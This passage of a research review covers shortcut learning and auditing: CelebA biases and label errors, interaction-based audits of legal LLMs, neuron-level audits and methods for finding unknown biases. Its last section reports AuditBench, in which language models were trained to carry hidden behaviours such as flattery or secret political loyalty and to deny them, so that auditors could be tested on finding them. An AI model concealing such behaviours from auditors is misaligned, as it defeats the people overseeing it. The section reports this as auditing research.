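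They then trained networks to minimise the error on the worst group instead of the average error. This made no difference while the networks could fit the training images perfectly. When they also stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3% and overall accuracy fell to 91.8%.

Worst-group accuracy on blond hair and gender is now a routine test, and *HSFM* (2026) calls CelebA a standard benchmark for it. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos ran the test on 194 models that match images with text. When they grouped the models by training data, the highest group average was 86.2%.

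The test works because someone already knows to split blond people by gender. A table in *SAGE* (2026) shows how much that knowledge matters. One method, JTT, trains a network, then trains a second one with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. It reached 81.1% accuracy on the worst group when the validation images, which researchers use to choose a method's settings, had group labels, and 40.6% when they didn't. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that such labels are rarely available in practice.

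A method that suggested which groups to check would therefore be valuable, and the CelebA failure modes are evidence that Zhang and colleagues' method can do this. Its ranking of single attributes is less useful for this purpose. Blond hair ranked 31st of 39, among the better-learned attributes. That does not contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who used a different network trained only on hair colour. But the ranking averages over each attribute's labelled pairs, typically about thirty, so it can hide one badly biased pair.

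### Wrong labels and cropped faces

Both the training and the scoring depend on CelebA's labels, and many of these are wrong. Wu and colleagues measured how often their two annotators agreed and chose twelve attributes that people label consistently. They then compared CelebA's labels for these attributes with a consensus of two people who saw only the cropped faces. The consensus rejected 55.8% of the "wearing necklace" labels, 30% of the "wearing necktie" labels and 17% of the "wearing earrings" labels. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original labellers may have seen the full pictures, where a necklace is visible below the crop, but they do not know how the labelling was done.

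In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) ran a smaller check in which three people judged 50 positive and 50 negative images for each attribute. The judges rejected 28% of the necktie labels, close to Wu's figure, but only 20% of the necklace labels. They agreed with 62% of the oval face labels and rejected half of the "bangs" labels. The researchers caution that these figures are only indications.

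The networks in the 2018 paper also saw cropped faces. Three of the five CelebA blind spots involve earrings, neckties or necklaces, one involves oval faces, and one involves bangs. Some of these blind spots plausibly reflect bad labels or missing parts of the picture, though nobody has tested this. A network can't use a necklace's features to learn how necklaces relate to attractiveness if the necklace is outside the image. Following the method would mean collecting more photographs of attractive people with necklaces, which would not help if the crop removed the necklaces again.

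The failure-mode scores have the same weakness. When a combination is rare, a small number of wrong labels can make up much of it, and the network's correct answers are then counted as errors. Wrong labels can also affect the later worst-group test. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows blond people whom CelebA labels as not blond.

Label errors can even produce the symptom that the 2018 paper attributes to misleading co-occurrence. Wu and colleagues found that about 21% of the faces labelled as not having a slightly open mouth did have one. They corrected the labels and trained the same type of network on each version. The network trained on the original labels was 94.1% accurate when tested on original labels, and the one trained on corrected labels was 95.5% accurate when tested on corrected labels. But heat maps showed that only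 the second network focused on the mouth. In the 2018 ranking, "mouth slightly open" was the fourth-best-learned of the 39 attributes.

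## What became of the idea in Zhang's later work and in model auditing?

Zhang later returned to the question of whether a correct answer rests on sound reasons, this time for large language models (LLMs). He is the corresponding author of *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), which studies models that read a criminal case and name the charge. Its method measures how each phrase in the case, alone or combined with others, affects the model's score for the charge, then compares the results with the opinions of people who know the law.

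### Interactions between phrases

The more strongly the model favours the words of the charge, the higher the score. To see what a phrase contributes, the researchers mask it by replacing the numbers that represent it inside the model with neutral values.

Suppose a text contains the phrases "threw a punch" and "fall into a coma". As an invented example, the score for "assault" is 0 with both phrases masked, 1 with only the punch visible, 0.5 with only the coma visible, and 2.5 with both visible. The separate effects add up to 1.5, so the two phrases together contribute an extra 1.0. This extra is their interaction:

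I(punch, coma) = 2.5 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.0

For a larger set of phrases, S, the interaction is whatever remains after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here v(T) is the score when only the phrases in T are visible, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of phrases in S and T. The effect of a single phrase also counts as an interaction.

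The researchers split each score into two parts. One part yields AND interactions, which contribute only when all their phrases are visible, as in the example. The other yields OR interactions, which contribute when at least one phrase is visible. They choose the split that minimizes the total size of all the effects. In a real case with these two phrases, "threw a punch" had an effect of 0.79 on the model SaulLM-7B, and its combination with "fall into a coma" added 0.17.

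Ten phrases allow 1,024 masked versions of a text and 2,048 possible interactions. The interactions add up to the model's exact score on every masked version, but algebra guarantees this for any function of ten phrases, however the model computes it. The more substantive claim is that a few interactions account for most of the score, so a person can read them.

In the punch case, the 50 largest interactions had an average size of 0.078 and the other 1,998 an average of 0.005, so the large ones add up to 3.9 and the small ones to about 10. The small ones may largely cancel out, but any statistic that ignores them depends on the cutoff the researchers choose.

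### What sixteen people thought the models should use

Two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases from each case. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases by majority vote into relevant, irrelevant and forbidden. Relevant phrases are direct reasons for the charge. Irrelevant phrases, such as "morning", give background. Forbidden phrases are serious but misleading, usually because they describe what somebody else did.

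An AND interaction counts as reliable if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. For an OR interaction, the researchers divide the effect equally among its phrases and count only the relevant phrases' portions as reliable. The reliable share is then:

reliable share = total size of reliable effects / total size of all effects

The formula ignores plus and minus signs and leaves out effects below a small threshold.

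The researchers tested two general-purpose models (Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) and two legal models (SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese). They used two English and three Chinese datasets, with 100 randomly selected cases per task. They report that in both the general and legal models, over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the charge.

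In their main example, Andy chases Charlie with an axe, bites him and slightly injures him. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. When asked about Andy, SaulLM answered "assault" and BAI-Law "intentional injury", both correct under the laws of the countries concerned. But only 41.5% of SaulLM's effects and 44.5% of BAI-Law's were reliable. The paper lists six of SaulLM's interactions:

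| Phrases | Effect on "assault" | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | 0.47 | Yes |
| "bit" | 0.33 | Yes |
| "bit" or "slightly injured" | 0.10 | Yes |
| "death" | −1.04 | No |
| "with a shovel" | 0.93 | No |
| "injuring" | 0.19 | No |

The three unreliable effects nearly cancel out, adding up to 0.08 compared with 0.90 for the reliable ones, so these parts of Bob's crime hardly changed the final score. The reliable share for these six interactions is still only 29%, because the formula adds up the sizes of the effects regardless of sign. The researchers regard cancellation as a flaw in itself, a sign of ambiguity in the model's judgement. Cancellation removed more than 60% of the total effect in 14 of their 15 combinations of model and dataset.

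Masking may explain the effect of "with a shovel" on its own without any flaw in the model. The effect is measured on a text in which the other nine phrases are blank, including everything Andy did. A model that relies on the only clue left may still correctly match each action to the person who did it when given the whole text.

A second example is more convincing because the answer itself changed. In it, two men rob Andy at knifepoint on his way home from work. SaulLM answered "robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer, although the victim's job should make no difference.

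The individual interactions showed this bias more clearly than the reliable share, which stayed between about 81% and 84% whatever Andy's job. One interaction, between his occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings", fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when his job was changed from judge to volunteer. It counted as reliable because "belongings" was a relevant phrase and the occupation was irrelevant rather than forbidden.

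### What changed after 2018

Like the 2018 paper, the legal study extracts what a network relies on, asks people what it should rely on, and treats conflicts between the two as flaws. Zhang and his co-authors do not cite the 2018 paper or claim a connection to it, so the connection is inferred from the similar methods. They call the correctness of a model's internal patterns a "long-overlooked" issue, although the 2018 paper had already raised it for image classifiers.

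| | 2018 method | Legal study |
|---|---|---|
| What it extracts | How far two attributes rely on the same units | How phrases affect one answer |
| What people label | Pairs of attributes, once per dataset | Phrases, in every case |
| What counts as wrong | A pair that differs from other pairs with the same label | An effect with a forbidden phrase or no relevant one |
| Data it needs | Training images and their labels | Cases to explain |

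The 2018 method had to assume that the network had learned most relationships properly. The most important change is that the legal study identifies errors without this assumption. It could hardly have found that over half of the effects were unreliable if it had treated the model's usual behaviour as normal. It also doesn't need a second attribute that shares the same shortcut.

The method requires more labelling. A task of 100 cases has 1,000 phrases, which means 16,000 judgements if all 16 people label every phrase. The method can also detect problems only in the ten phrases someone has chosen for each case.

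The best feature of the 2018 experiments was a test of whether the flaws predict errors, and the legal study has no such test. When the researchers compared the two legal models, they explained only cases that the models had judged correctly. They don't report whether a low reliable share makes a wrong answer more likely.

They also found that interactions among a few phrases dominated, and concluded that this challenged the belief that LLMs can carry out long chains of reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, and the result does not describe the leading models of 2026. The four models have 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the prompt in the legal-model comparison asked for the charge in one word, which left no room to reason in writing.

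### Interactions or neurons?

In 2018 Zhang looked for inference patterns in the units, or neurons, of a single layer. He has since moved away from individual neurons. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) argue that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because they belong to the whole network and recur across inputs and models.

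They measured interactions in image classifiers, language models and a network for 3D shapes. On average, 10 to 79 interactions per input had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The 100 largest reproduced the scores on masked inputs almost perfectly (R² = 0.997, where 1 is perfect). This supports the idea that a person could read a network's main patterns.

One of their tests used CelebA, the face dataset used in the 2018 paper. They took 50 faces with eyeglasses, marked nine parts on each, such as the eyes, nose and hair, and computed the interactions in a network trained to detect eyeglasses. The 100 most common interactions included, on average, 83.0% of the noticeable ones in a face. A reviewer could therefore check one list instead of analyzing every picture from scratch.

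But the test measured only whether interactions recur, not whether they make sense, so a network that consistently detected eyeglasses from the hair would also do well. The same procedure could show whether the mouth or the eyes drive the score in the 2018 paper's lipstick example, but Zhang, Ren and Lou do not report such a test.

A similar problem affects their test of which interactions generalise. They trained two networks on separate halves of an image collection and checked which interactions appeared in both networks. More than 70% of the effect of single image parts appeared in both, compared with about a third for combinations of six. Simple patterns therefore seem less likely to be quirks of one training run. But a misleading coincidence found throughout the collection will be in both halves, so a biased pattern can pass this test too.

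The paper's abstract also proposes "communicative learning", in which people would inspect a network's interactions and adjust them directly. This would go further than the 2018 remedy of collecting more pictures, but the paper describes no procedure for making the adjustments and no experiment with them.

Zhang, Ren and Lou argue less convincingly against neurons than for interactions. They say that individual neurons do not transfer between inputs and models as interactions do, but they report no experiment on neurons. They also concede that interactions are not the only possible way to represent what a network has learned.

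There is also evidence from mechanistic interpretability, which explains networks through the roles of their internal parts. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe each neuron by the image patches that activate it most. They use a second AI model, which can compare pictures with text, to turn those patches into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. This lets them compare neurons from different networks, and they found that two networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, shared concepts such as birds.

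Unlike an interaction, a neuron also has a location in the network. When Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron that responded to palm trees, they could trace it to particular training pictures and see that it also mattered for recognising thatch and swimming trunks. But one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which made one of the networks they studied harder to audit.

Their audit resembles the 2018 method more closely than Zhang's own later work does. For each class of object, a person lists valid concepts and misleading ones. The program then uses cosine similarity to match every neuron with concepts from both lists, and measures how much each neuron matters for the class. For "ox", the network relied on curved horns, but also on palm trees, carts and Indian people, who often appear with oxen in the training pictures. In each of 26 further classes, at least one important neuron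 did not match a valid concept. The network used snow to recognise shovels and children to recognise screwdrivers.

That is a strict standard, since snow is a reasonable clue to a shovel. Dreyer and colleagues therefore also tested the network on generated pictures without oxen. A palm tree, a cart or a person alone rarely produced an "ox" score like that of a real ox. When a picture contained all three, the network ranked "ox" among its top five answers more than half the time.

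The program also flags important neurons that match nothing on either list. The palm trees were found this way, along with a watermark on some of the pictures. A person still has to work out what the flagged neurons respond to.

### Can explanations reveal a bias that nobody has named?

Finding an unexpected bias is much harder than confirming a suspected one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting biases in networks that classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as biased only if adding the artefact to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class.

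They then tried heat maps, TCAV and rankings of the training pictures. TCAV measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user defines with examples, and the rankings order the training pictures by their influence on an answer. Someone who knew what to look for could find the tag and the stripes with heat maps or TCAV, but had trouble finding the blur. When the artefact was unknown, none of the three methods detected it conclusively. Heat maps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it.

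In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned some of them about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Biased network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Biased network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
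| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the biased network. Without a warning, heat maps and TCAV made people more cautious, lowering the network's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, offered a partial reply. They replaced the human reader with a classifier trained to predict from an explanation whether the network behind it was biased. For each artefact they trained 100 biased and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing. On one dataset, the classifier was right at least 98.7% of the time from heat maps alone, compared with 50% for guessing. It succeeded even on pictures without the artefact, where the heat maps showed nothing a person would notice.

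The explanations evidently contain information about the bias that people can't see. But the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with the same artefact, so somebody had to know about the bias first. Cardozo and colleagues did not show how to find a bias without such examples.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test the 2018 method, which falls between their two conditions. It ranks all the labelled pairs of attributes, so its user doesn't have to guess which pair has gone wrong. But it can compare only attributes on its list, and a hospital tag would not be on a list of age groups. The tag could show up indirectly if it made two age groups share units in an unexpected way. More likely, it would raise the score for one group and lower the scores for the others. The method would then find negative relationships, which people expect between groups that exclude each other. A blurred background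 would probably be even harder to detect, since the method relies on different attributes having different locations.

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, searched for biases without a list of candidates. They used a generative model, a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Changing those numbers in one direction might make a face look older or turn it to the side. Their algorithm searches for the direction that changes the classifier's score most, and penalizes directions that change the attribute the classifier is meant to detect. A person then looks at the resulting series of pictures and names what is changing.

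The search found that a bedroom classifier was sensitive to the number of beds, a cat classifier to the shade of the fur, and a tower classifier to whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower. Few people would have thought to list these attributes. Again, a person has to judge whether these sensitivities are biases.

Accuracy on faces was poor. On CelebA, Li and Xu's method found directions that had an average cosine of 0.06 with the direction they took to be the true bias. Two random directions in their generative model's 512-dimensional latent space would have an average cosine of about 0.035, ignoring sign. The "true" bias was only a best guess from a few candidates. Li and Xu present the search for unknown biased attributes as a new problem and do not cite the 2018 paper.

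### Searching for hidden behaviour in language models

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues set a similar problem for language models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. By varying the training, they produced 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

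The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the target. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, without looking inside the target.

Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into more readable features, made little difference on any type of model.

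Part of the problem was the investigator, a small model called Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to use a helpful tool, separate evidence from noise, or form a hypothesis from good evidence. As with the heat maps, the information could be present without the reader recognising it. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools.

The hidden behaviours were also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how to test explanations of language models, cautions that results on planted behaviours can vary greatly with the training method and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The 2018 paper's test of failure modes has an advantage here because the networks learned those flaws in ordinary training.
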